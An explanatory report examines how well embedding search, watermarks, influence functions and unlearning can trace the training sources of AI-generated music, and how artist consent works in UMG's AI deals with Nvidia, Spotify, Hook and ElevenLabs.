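Yu and Liu (2026), in *TrueMuse*, tested how well embeddings find the sources of AI-generated music, though they did not test SoundPatrol's system. They gave 648 copies of three music generators extra training on between one and six clips each, so they knew what each copy had just learned from. They then generated about 95,000 pieces of music, hid the source clips among 228,000 unrelated ones, and used four embedding models to search for them. This is how many of the source clips appeared in the top ten results, on average:

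| What the clips had in common | Source clips found |
|---|---|
| An instrument | 46.5% |
| A musician | 30.5% |
| A melody | 23.9% |
| A genre | 10.1% |

Embeddings clearly do better than guessing, which would find almost none of the clips. But fewer than one in four searches for a melody succeeded, and melody is what songwriters most often sue over. Each search also returned ten results when at most three could be correct, so a record label that acted on every result would make at least seven false accusations out of ten.

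Commercial generators are probably harder to check because they learn from millions of songs. When Yu and Liu used six clips instead of three, the share they found fell from 30.9% to 21.0%, even with an improved search.

### Watermarks and provenance labels

The developer of a music generator can add a watermark, a pattern too faint to hear that software can detect. The developer can also attach a provenance label, signed data in the file that records which tool made the track. Either would help a streaming service keep AI tracks out of Music Flamingo's search results, or at least mark them.

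Both methods work only if the developer cooperates, and people who upload AI tracks to collect fraudulent royalties can choose a generator that uses neither. Converting a file can also remove its labels. Sony AI's *Protecting Creators Rights in the Age of AI* includes research on whether audio authentication survives compression and file conversion.

Even a perfect watermark would normally show only which generator made a track. It wouldn't show whose songs the generator had learned from.

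### How researchers define influence

Estimating the effect of training songs on an output is called training-data attribution. Researchers usually define a song's influence by what would happen without it. They measure the model's error on a generated track, meaning how badly the model predicts it, and compare this with the error of a model that never heard the song:

influence = error of the model trained without the song − error of the model trained on everything

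If the error rises from 0.50 to 0.53 when the song is missing, the song's influence is 0.03. If the error doesn't change, the influence is zero. The influence can also be negative, which means the model does better without the song.

Nobody can calculate exactly how removing each song from the training data would change a large model. For 115,000 songs, this would take 115,000 extra training runs, one without each song, and Suno trained on tens of millions of recordings. Training also involves some randomness, so the measured effect of removing a single item can vary from run to run, as Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*.

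Gradient methods avoid retraining. For any piece of music, a program can calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each of the model's weights to reduce its error on that piece. If the same changes would reduce the error on both a training song and the generated track, the song probably helped the model make the track. The simplest method multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the products. For a model with only two weights, gradients of (2, 1) and (3, −1) give a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5.

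More careful methods, called influence functions, also account for how the weights affect one another. Doing this exactly requires a table with an entry for every pair of weights. For a fairly small generator with 400 million weights, the table would have 160 quadrillion entries, so researchers use compressed approximations.

Unlearning methods instead change the model to make it forget something. Forgetting each training song in turn would still take far too long, so researchers at Sony AI do the reverse. They make the model forget the generated track, then check which training songs it has become worse at predicting:

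influence ≈ error on the song after forgetting the track − error on the song before

Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026) compares this to pulling a book off a tightly packed shelf, where the books that fall over are the ones that were leaning on it.

### Sony's experiment with 115,000 songs

The Sony study *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025) used a music generator trained on 115,000 tracks, or about 4,356 hours. To test their method, the researchers made the model forget 40 of those tracks, one at a time. If the method worked, the forgotten track would have the highest influence score each time.

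With the best settings, the method ranked the right track first. With others, the right track ranked about 6,600th on average. The model adds silence to the end of short tracks, so the method had partly measured the effect of forgetting silence. Another version ranked the right track first but kept listing some very short tracks as influences on unrelated music. These faults are easy to fix once noticed, but a musician who saw only the final royalty statement would have no way to detect them.

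This was also a fairly easy test, because it resembles the case where a generator reproduces a training track exactly. The researchers then generated 16 new tracks, for which nobody knew the right answer, and compared their scores with those from four other methods. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement:

| Method | Correlation with Sony's unlearning scores |
|---|---|
| LPIPS (similarity inside the generator) | 0.56 |
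| CLAP (general audio embeddings) | 0.46 |
| CLEWS (embeddings for finding versions of a song) | 0.32 |
| RPS (another method that looks inside the generator) | 0.11 |

If a service switched from one of these methods to another, it could end up paying quite different musicians.

The method is also expensive. Scoring the whole collection for one generated track took about five hours on eight H100 chips, which Complete Music Update puts at about $250. A service that generated 1,000 tracks a day would spend about $250,000 a day on attribution. The cost rises with the number of training songs, so a collection a hundred times larger would cost roughly $25,000 per track. A service could check only the tracks that earn money, but few would earn that much.

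Press coverage made the technology sound more finished than it was. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that it could produce results such as "30% of the music used by The Beatles and 10% by Queen". Complete Music Update pointed out that the method gives scores for tracks, not percentages for artists.

In May 2026, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues at Sony wrote in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* that current attribution methods aren't reliable enough for real-world use. Their new unlearning method beat existing ones by a large margin on three collections of images, but they did not test it on music.

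One of their results suggests a deeper problem with the definition of influence. When they removed a random 40% of the training images and retrained the model from scratch, it still produced very similar pictures. If a music generator behaves the same way, removing one song will usually barely change its output.

Suppose two singers have nearly identical styles. If either is missing from the training data, the model can learn the style from the other, so each has an influence close to zero. The model needs at least one of them, but a royalty based on this formula would pay both almost nothing. Other formulas, such as Shapley values, share the credit by averaging over many combinations of training songs, but calculating them exactly would take even more retraining.

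### Songs that score high for everything

Gradient methods can fail in a different way, by identifying the same songs as influences on almost everything a model produces. In *ARIA*, Han, Panahi and Tatar tested several of these methods on a generator that builds audio in three stages. In the worst case, the scores for different tracks had an average correlation of 0.997, so they barely depended on which track was being explained.

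They also tested four gradient methods on a piano model for which other researchers had measured influence by retraining. The best method's predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with the retraining results, and the worst had 0.09. Deng and colleagues, however, reported a "reasonably high" correlation with retraining in their own experiments and concluded that royalties based on influence were feasible. The difference may come from the models and music used in each study, which is a good reason to test a method on the actual generator before using it to pay anyone.

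Han, Liu and colleagues looked more closely at the songs that always score high. They trained four generators further on 10,000 tracks from MTG-Jamendo, the dataset at the centre of Jamendo's lawsuit against Nvidia, and generated 480 pieces with each. They then isolated the part of each training clip's score that was the same for every generated piece. This part accounted for between 1% and 65% of the variation in scores, depending on the method and the generator.

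The scores were more than noise. When the researchers removed the 10% of clips with the highest common scores and retrained the generators, they got worse at predicting their earlier output than when a random 10% was removed. Removing the clips that scored highest for particular pieces mainly worsened predictions of those pieces. The effects were consistent but small, changing the probability the model gave to each unit of audio by at most about 2%.

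A training clip might get a high attribution score for every song the model generates because it taught the model something all songs need. Paying its owner every time could then be fair, but a musician who expected to be paid for particular songs would find the results baffling. Even with better measurement, the companies would need to decide whether to pay for this general influence or for influence on particular songs.

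### Why similarity doesn't prove influence

A generated blues song may resemble thousands of recordings because they all use the same chord pattern. The model could have learned the pattern from any of them. A model can also learn about rhythm or recording quality from a song that doesn't sound much like the one it generates.

Deng and colleagues compared similarity with estimates of influence. The two measures matched for the most influential pieces but not well overall. Han, Liu and colleagues, summarizing this research, report that some songs that resembled the output had a negative influence.

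Similarity is still useful in court, because infringement depends partly on how close an output is to a protected work. A publisher that finds its melody in an AI track doesn't need to know what share of the track came from each training song, although those shares are needed to calculate royalties based on influence.

What an embedding captures also depends on how its developers trained the model. In the *ARIA* experiments, one popular embedding model mostly grouped songs by timbre and harmony, while two others did this much less. Music Flamingo's encoder captures genre much better than key, so if UMG and Nvidia build a detection tool on it, the tool might be good at finding songs in the same genre but bad at finding a copied tune, which is the part that copyright protects.

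### Recording the inputs instead

If a service logs which recordings go into a track, it doesn't need to trace them afterwards. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests MixAudio, a generator that takes audio instead of text as its instructions. A user might supply one recording for the guitar sound and another for the chords, and the system keeps a record of both. Most of the researchers work for Neutune, the company that makes MixAudio.

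A record of inputs would be misleading if the generator ignored them, so the researchers tested whether swapping an input recording changed the output. When they replaced the recording meant to control timbre, the output's similarity in timbre to the new recording rose from 0.63 to 0.89, and the harmony stayed much the same. When they replaced the recording meant to control harmony, the harmony followed the new recording and the timbre barely changed.

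The generator could also reproduce songs from its training data that the user hadn't supplied. The researchers searched for copies in 994 generated parts, such as bass lines and drum tracks. Their detection software flagged 59, and listeners judged that one reproduced significant material whose owner was missing from the record. This rate is low, but the software could have missed other copies.

This approach suits some of UMG's other deals better than the Nvidia partnership. If a fan chooses a song to remix on the platform UMG and ElevenLabs are planning, the service can identify whose song it is and pay for that use without estimating anything. Whether and how to pay the musicians whose work trained the underlying model would remain a separate question.

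### Which methods could work for Music Flamingo

Because Music Flamingo produces text, some of these methods apply only to what goes in. Others would matter only if the artist incubator produces tools that generate audio:

| Method | With Music Flamingo | With a music generator |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | Name the people on each song a search finds | Name the people on any recording the user supplies |
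| Fingerprinting | Identify the song a user submits | Find recordings copied into the output |
| Embeddings | Find songs that sound like the one submitted | Find covers and close imitations |
| Watermarks and labels | Filter AI tracks out of search results | Mark the output as AI-generated |
| Training-data attribution | Possible in principle, but of little use for payment | Estimate which songs shaped the output |
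| Input records | Count how often the service analyses or recommends a song | Record which songs the user supplied |

A developer could calculate influence for Music Flamingo by measuring the model's error on a description instead of a piece of music. But if the model describes a song as bright synth-pop at 125 beats per minute, it probably learned to do so from thousands of songs and from text that other AI models wrote about them. Dividing a payment among all these sources would cost far more than the description is worth.

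Lyrics are an exception. If Music Flamingo reproduced a memorized verse, ordinary text-matching software could identify the song, and the publisher could ask for payment.

A search tool also leads listeners to songs that already earn royalties when played. The main use left to pay for is training on the recordings, and a fee for each recording or catalogue would cover that without any need to estimate influence.

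### How a measurement error moves money

Here is an invented example of a royalty based on influence. Suppose a music generator earns $1,000 for rightsholders, and three songs share it according to their scores:

payment = $1,000 × song's score ÷ total of all scores

Now suppose the third song's true score is 0.2, but the method reports 0.4.

| Song | True score | Correct payment | Reported score | Actual payment |
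|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | $500 | 0.5 | $417 |
| B | 0.3 | $300 | 0.3 | $250 |
| C | 0.2 | $200 | 0.4 | $333 |

The method measured songs A and B correctly, but their owners still lose a total of $133. The owner of A can't find the mistake by checking A's score, because the error is in C's score. An audit would need access to every score and probably to the model itself.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, found that two attribution methods could rank musicians in a similar order but give them scores that differed by orders of magnitude. The ranking may be good enough for a list of credits, but payments depend on the scores themselves.

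### Royalties or a flat fee

Deng and colleagues prefer royalties to one-off licences because royalties rise with the income of the service that pays them. If a generator's revenue grows tenfold, a musician with a fixed share earns ten times as much. A musician paid a flat fee of $300 gets the same amount whether the generator succeeds or fails. But if the royalty depends on a noisy score, the musician's income depends partly on luck.

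Zhang and colleagues worked out how a contract could balance these risks. Their formula is:

royalty rate = informativeness ÷ risk aversion

The rate can't go below 0 or above 1. Informativeness measures how much a musician's true contribution tends to rise when the score rises, and risk aversion measures how much the musician dislikes unpredictable income. If the variance of the random errors is nine times that of the true contributions, informativeness is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1. With a risk aversion of 1, the musician would then get 10% of the revenue linked to the score, plus a fixed fee. With perfect scores, the rate would be 100%.

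To see how informative real scores are, the researchers used Stable Audio Open, a music generator from Stability AI, and 22 catalogues of music. They compared two methods' scores with what happened when they left a whole catalogue out of training. Leaving out whole catalogues takes far fewer training runs than leaving out songs one by one, and a catalogue usually has one owner to pay.

A flat fee performed best for nearly all the catalogues. For six of the 22 catalogues, higher scores under one of the methods went with lower true contributions. The researchers got a similar result when they tested different methods on 100 catalogues of written melodies and chords.

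Their formula assumes that someone wants musicians' pay to reflect their contribution. They show that a company interested only in profit would always choose a flat fee, because musicians want extra money to accept an uncertain royalty. AI companies therefore have little reason to fund better attribution unless labels or artists demand it or the law requires it.

Paying by attribution score could also encourage cheating. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026), a paper on language models, cites research on data suppliers who manipulate their own scores. Some musicians might do the same, especially if they learned what makes a song score high regardless of what the model generates. Flat fees per track have a similar weakness because they reward uploading thousands of tracks.

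For now, the best combination seems to be a flat fee for training and a royalty for uses that a service can count, such as remixes of a chosen song, because neither payment requires estimating how much a song influenced an output.

Some companies are moving faster than this. In July 2026, SOCAN, the Canadian rights society that is also pursuing Suno, approved the startup Musical AI to provide attribution services. Musical AI produces reports on how each source influenced an AI track, which can be used to calculate royalties, according to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026). A month earlier, Warner bought Sureel AI, whose system records how AI models use the elements of a song. ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026) reported that Sureel will keep operating as an independent platform,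 but other labels may hesitate to let a Warner-owned company calculate what they are due.

Rightsholders could ask any such provider to run the same kind of test as Han, Liu and colleagues. The provider would remove the highest-scoring songs, retrain a small generator, and check whether its output changes more than it would after removing songs at random.

### How UMG shares AI income with artists

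UMG has not published a rule for dividing its AI income, including the settlement money from Udio. Artists who opt in to Udio's new service are supposed to earn money when the model trains on their music, but the rate is not public. The American Federation of Musicians' lawsuit concerns session players' share. It is not clear whether the Nvidia partnership produces any income to share.

A label that receives a lump sum for millions of recordings has to decide how to divide it. It could pay the same amount for every recording, which would favour artists with large back catalogues, or divide the money by each artist's share of streams, which would favour current stars. Both rules are easy to apply, but neither measures how much a song contributed to a model.

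The artist's contract then determines how much of the money reaches the artist. If UMG allocates $1,000 to a singer whose royalty rate is 20%, the singer's share is $200. But if the singer's past royalties haven't covered the advance, the label would normally keep the $200 and count it toward the advance. UMG could then truthfully say it had shared the income, even though the singer had received no cash.

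UMG could explain how it divides AI income, and whether it deducts unpaid advances, without revealing the price of any licence.

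## Artist consent and the artist incubator

UMG's clearest promise to ask artists before making AI deals came in a memo Lucian Grainge sent to staff on 13 October 2025, twelve weeks before the Nvidia partnership. Music Business Worldwide published the full text in *Sir Lucian Grainge on UMG’s AI policy*. Grainge wrote that, unless the artist consents, UMG "will NOT license any model" that uses their voice or builds new songs from their existing ones. He didn't mention Nvidia, but "any model" should include Nvidia's.

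Music Flamingo produces text, so it neither remixes songs nor imitates singers. UMG could let Nvidia analyse its recordings and train on them without asking any artist, and still keep Grainge's promise. If the artist incubator developed tools that remix songs or imitate singers, UMG would have to ask the artists.

### What Grainge promised

Grainge probably didn't mean the promise in its broadest sense, which would cover almost everything. In that sense, any model that learns from a singer's recordings "uses" her voice, and every song a generator makes draws on existing songs. But elsewhere in the memo, he objects to AI companies training on copyrighted material without "owner consent", and the owner of a recording is often UMG. He mentions the artist's consent only for voices and new songs.

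Complete Music Update's *Lucian Grainge says artist consent will be sought on AI deals* (2025) also concluded that UMG would not ask artists about other uses, and that the promise gave them little new. An AI company or label can't safely imitate a singer without asking them, and most publishing contracts require a songwriter's approval for an adaptation. On this view, Grainge had mainly listed the cases in which UMG's lawyers were "certain creator consent is going to be required".

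Complete Music Update is a little harsh here. Britain had no publicity right (a legal right to control the use of one's identity) when the criticism was published, so British singers gained a promise of control that the law didn't clearly give them. Performers who sing other people's songs may also benefit. They don't have a songwriter's right to refuse an adaptation, but Grainge promised to ask the artist.

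*Sir Lucian Grainge Just Drew the Brightest Line Yet on AI*, from the artists' advocates at The Trichordist, also praised Grainge for refusing to work with bad actors whatever the consequences. It inferred that AI companies would have to submit to audits and prove that they had obtained their data lawfully. Grainge didn't go that far. He said UMG would consider only models "trained responsibly", and he didn't mention audits.

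UMG's later statements fit the narrow reading, though none directly replies to Complete Music Update. In May 2026, hours after UMG announced a deal with Spotify for AI covers and remixes, Grainge said of the deal that "Name and likeness, voice are all opt in", as Wieduwilt (2026) reported in *Lucian Grainge draws UMG's AI line*. He didn't include recordings in that list. In June, after the American Federation of Musicians sued UMG over its AI licences, a spokesperson told Music Week that UMG was "striking responsible AI licensing agreements to ensure they are compensated", referring to artists and songwriters. The spokesperson addressed pay but not permission, which the artists' groups were also asking about.

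Complete Music Update reported the same month that the major labels were still not seeking general consent before licensing music for AI training. UMG can cite its deal with Udio, in which artists are supposed to opt in, as evidence that it sometimes does more than Grainge promised.

The promise concerns what UMG will license to others, so it doesn't clearly apply to models that UMG's own machine learning lab trains. It is also company policy, not a term in anyone's contract, so UMG could change it and an artist would probably have no way to enforce it.

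### Four uses of one song

Suppose a singer on a UMG label records a song that she wrote with a friend. UMG owns the recording, and its publishing arm manages her half of the composition. Another publisher manages the friend's half. Here is who could normally allow an AI company to use the song:

| Use | Who could authorise it | Does Grainge's promise apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing it for search | The label and both publishers, unless an existing licence or a copyright exception already allows it | No |
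| Training Music Flamingo on it | The label and both publishers, unless an exception applies | Probably not |
| Generating a remix | The label and both publishers, usually with the songwriters' approval | Yes |
| Cloning the singer's voice | The singer | Yes |

Music Flamingo has to process a copy of a song to describe it, though it doesn't have to keep the copy. A streaming service already stores the song under licences from the label and publishers, and those licences may allow analysis. In the European Union, a company with lawful access to a work can copy it for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right. Universal Music Group's website links to a "Reservation of Rights" page, presumably to do this.

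A singer usually has no say in whether Music Flamingo describes her song, and few singers would expect one, since streaming services have long sorted songs by genre and mood without asking. She might benefit more from a right to correct the description than from a right to refuse it. If the model put her song in the wrong genre, she would want UMG to fix the mistake, not remove the song from search.

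When a song is used to train AI, the singer's contract matters most. Many American record contracts let a label include recordings in a blanket licence, which covers a large part of the catalogue at once. Several leading artists' lawyers knew that labels could use this wording to put artists' work into AI training without individual approval, according to AXS TV's summary of an April 2026 Billboard report. One of the lawyers, Jason Boyarski, said some labels had already taken the position that they "technically don't need special approvals to train", the website Music AI Partners reported.

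A singer with a good lawyer may have negotiated the right to approve AI uses of her recordings. But The AI Musicpreneur (2026), another site that summarised Billboard's findings, says such rights don't cover blanket licences. If so, she could stop UMG from licensing her song to Nvidia individually, but not as part of a whole catalogue.

Music Business Worldwide noted that some contracts now mention AI training explicitly, particularly in Germany and France. A German singer can try to have such a clause removed from a draft contract, but an American singer may have agreed to AI training years ago in a clause that never mentioned AI. The AI Musicpreneur names Sony's B1 Recordings, Believe and BMG as companies that have used explicit clauses. It doesn't name UMG, whose contracts with artists are private.

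Labels and artists disagree mainly about whether a broad clause in an old contract amounts to consent. A label can argue that a singer who signed in 2005 accepted an advance and, in return, let it decide how to license her recordings, and that it doesn't ask her about every playlist or compilation either. The singer can reply that nobody could have explained what a music generator was when she signed. The label may well have the better legal argument, at least in the United States, but she did not make a choice about AI.

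UMG, the largest record company in the world, could afford to ask every artist for consent, although labels can also argue that this is impractical. UMG has more than three million recordings, and spending one minute on each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working full-time for a year. It could save most of that time by asking each artist once about all of their recordings. Older recordings would be harder, because some of the performers have died or lost touch with the label.

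The session musicians on the recording would probably not have a veto. The musicians' union is suing UMG for notice and payment, so even if it won on every claim, they wouldn't gain the right to refuse.

Generating a remix uses both the recording and the composition, so the rights of the friend who co-wrote the song matter. In the United States, one co-owner of a song can grant a non-exclusive licence without the others' consent, as The Trichordist explains. In Britain, all the co-owners normally have to agree. In practice, publishers often license only their own share, so a remix service would usually need permission from both co-owners.

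Grainge's wording is less clear about the friend. He promised to ask before a model generates songs from "an artist's existing songs", and a songwriter who doesn't perform may not count as an artist. Complete Music Update assumed he meant songwriters too. The friend's publishing contract would probably give him a right of approval anyway, but contracts can change, and UMG doesn't control what other publishers agree with their writers.

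Owning a recording doesn't give UMG the right to imitate the singer's voice. In 1988, a US appeals court let Bette Midler pursue a claim over a Ford commercial in which a backup singer had imitated her, even though the advertising agency had licensed the song. American publicity rights vary by state, and Congress has been discussing a national rule for AI imitations. A service would also need the publishers' permission if the cloned voice sang a song they control.

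Grainge's promise applies to voice cloning, but he didn't say what form consent has to take. In their June 2026 open letter, artists' groups said that artists and songwriters who sign new deals have to "surrender their moral, image and personality rights without negotiation". If a singer signed such a deal, her label could say she had consented to every later use of her voice. For this reason, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* advises artists to check their contracts for wording on voice, likeness and machine learning. A promise to ask before each new use would protect them much better.

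### What artists can refuse in UMG's later deals

UMG has since announced three deals that give artists some choice, and all of them involve fans changing existing songs.

In May 2026, Spotify and UMG announced a tool that would let paying subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs by "participating artists and songwriters". Alex Norström, Spotify's co-chief executive, called it "grounded in consent, credit, and compensation". The companies didn't explain how artists would sign up, but Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal* (2026) described participation as opt-in. The deal covers both recordings and compositions, so the friend in the example should have a choice too, provided his publisher also has a deal with Spotify.

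This choice appears to be real. Artists will decide for themselves whether to take part, even if their label has already licensed its catalogue, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report. Spotify and UMG have been meeting artists individually to persuade them, which wouldn't have been necessary if UMG could have included everyone without asking. One person familiar with the plans said today's stars had been harder to sign up than some veteran acts.

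A track made with the tool may also require consent from two performers. The Financial Times gave the example of a version that sounds as if a different artist is covering the song. If a fan asked for one singer's ballad in another singer's voice, Grainge's promise would require UMG to ask both singers, assuming both were UMG artists. Spotify plans to pay royalties to the artists behind the original song. It is unclear what the singer whose voice is used would earn.

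Artists who refuse to take part could still lose income and chart position. Gustav Söderström, Spotify's other co-chief executive, said that a fan's remix "actually increases the share of the streaming pool that you get". If the pool stays the same size, a singer who refused could earn less even if fans played her songs as often as before, because her share would shrink. The new subscription fees, which may be $4 to $5 a month, could make up for this if Spotify added enough of the money to the pool. Spotify also plans to count plays of a remix towards the original song's chart position, which would help artists who agree and push others down the chart.

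UMG's August 2026 deal with the remix app Hook offers the most detailed controls. Artists and rightsholders decide which songs fans can use, what fans can do with them and where they can share the results, according to Music Week's *UMG strikes landmark partnership with social music platform Hook*. For example, artists and rightsholders can allow remixes but switch off video clips. They get paid when a fan makes something and again when people share it.

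But UMG and Hook don't say who decides if the artist and the rightsholder disagree. "Artists and rightsholders decide" could mean that both have to agree, or that whoever owns the recording has the final word. Under the second reading, if UMG owned the singer's recording and wanted it on Hook, she could object but couldn't block it.

The September 2026 agreement with ElevenLabs is closer to Spotify's. ElevenLabs is developing a platform where fans can make remixes, mashups and new interpretations of songs by participating artists and songwriters. Universal Music Group and ElevenLabs use neither "consent" nor "opt-in" in their joint announcement, though "participating" suggests that artists can decline. They also promise "personalized vocal experiences" without explaining them. These could involve adding a fan's own voice to a track, which the singer might not mind, or having a copy of the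 singer's voice perform a song about the fan's birthday, for which UMG would need her consent under Grainge's promise.

For Spotify and ElevenLabs, a "participating" artist is one whose songs fans can use, but neither company says whether the AI models learn only from participating artists. A singer could keep her song out of fans' remixes by refusing to take part, but a model might still learn from it under a licence from UMG. Hook is a partial exception, having said in 2025 that it never trains algorithms on artists' music.

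The companies also don't say what happens when an artist agrees and later changes her mind. Spotify wants to let users put remixes in their playlists, so it would have to decide whether to delete existing remixes or only stop fans from making new ones. If a model had trained on her music, undoing that would be even harder.

UMG seems to expect choices like these to become standard in AI music services. Music Business Worldwide reported in April on patents linked to UMG for remix systems with built-in artist approval. For Music Flamingo, UMG could offer one setting for search, another for training and a third for any creation tools that come out of the incubator. An artist could then let fans find her songs but refuse to help build a music generator.

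### What is known about the incubator

The incubator is the only part of the Nvidia partnership designed around artists. In their creative laboratories, however, Universal Music Group and Nvidia promised to consult labels and publishers as well as musicians.

By early December 2026, eleven months later, neither company appeared to have publicly named a participant, explained how it would choose artists, or released a tool from the programme. They also did not appear to have said whether participants would be paid or who would own what they helped create.

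Artists may already be testing Nvidia's tools under confidentiality agreements. UMG and Hook worked together for two years and ran more than 30 campaigns with artists before they announced their licence. But UMG and Nvidia presented the incubator as proof that artists would be at the centre of their work, and nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether it exists.

The incubator's terms will matter as much as its opening date. Suppose a producer explains to Nvidia's engineers how a mixing tool should treat a singer's breaths, and they build the feature. Copyright protects the engineers' code but not the producer's idea, so the producer would own no part of the tool unless a contract said otherwise. A fee would be the simplest way to reward such help. Participants would also need to know whether Nvidia could train models on their sessions, as some critics fear.

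The participants would also need an agreement about the music. If a singer recorded a vocal during a test, she or her label would normally own the recording. But if the tool composed the chorus by itself, there might be no copyright in the chorus, because the US Copyright Office doesn't register AI-generated material without enough human authorship. An artist who planned to release the song would want to know this before the session.

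The companies have not promised participants the right to stop a release. Some may also be reluctant to criticise a tool publicly when they depend on UMG to promote their next album.

### Why advice from some artists isn't consent from all

An artist in the incubator can agree to let Nvidia use her own voice and any recordings and songs she controls, but she can't agree on behalf of anyone else. Even if every participant loved the tools, their agreement would not cover artists outside the incubator.

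Even a single track would often involve people who have not joined the incubator. A producer might join and want to test a remix tool on one of his hits, when the singer, her co-writer and the session drummer have not joined. Nvidia could not infer from the producer's enthusiasm what the singer wants. As the law firm Manatt points out, the people who contributed to a recording may disagree about how an AI platform can use it.

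Manatt also notes that an artist may welcome AI for some purposes and not for others. A singer who tests software for removing background noise from her vocals has not agreed to let the same company clone her voice. Nvidia would need to ask her separately about cloning, even though she is already in the programme.

The choice of participants could also make artists seem keener on AI than they are. Suppose UMG invites 100 artists, 20 accept, and 18 of those like the tools. UMG could truthfully announce that 90% of the artists in the incubator approved of the tools. But that would be only 18 of the 100 artists it invited, and many of the 80 who didn't join may have stayed away because they dislike AI.

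Spotify has had difficulty signing up current stars, which suggests this could happen. Olivia Rodrigo, a UMG artist, said in October that she would never use AI in her music and called this a "hard line". She was talking about her own work, not Spotify's tool or Nvidia, but an artist with that view is unlikely to spend a week at Abbey Road testing AI software. If UMG wanted to know what such artists think, it would have to ask them outside the incubator.

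The incubator could still improve consent if UMG and Nvidia asked participants to help design the permission settings as well as the music tools. Musicians would know whether they want one setting for a whole album or a separate one for each song, and how much notice they need before a new use begins. UMG would then have to offer those settings to artists outside the incubator.
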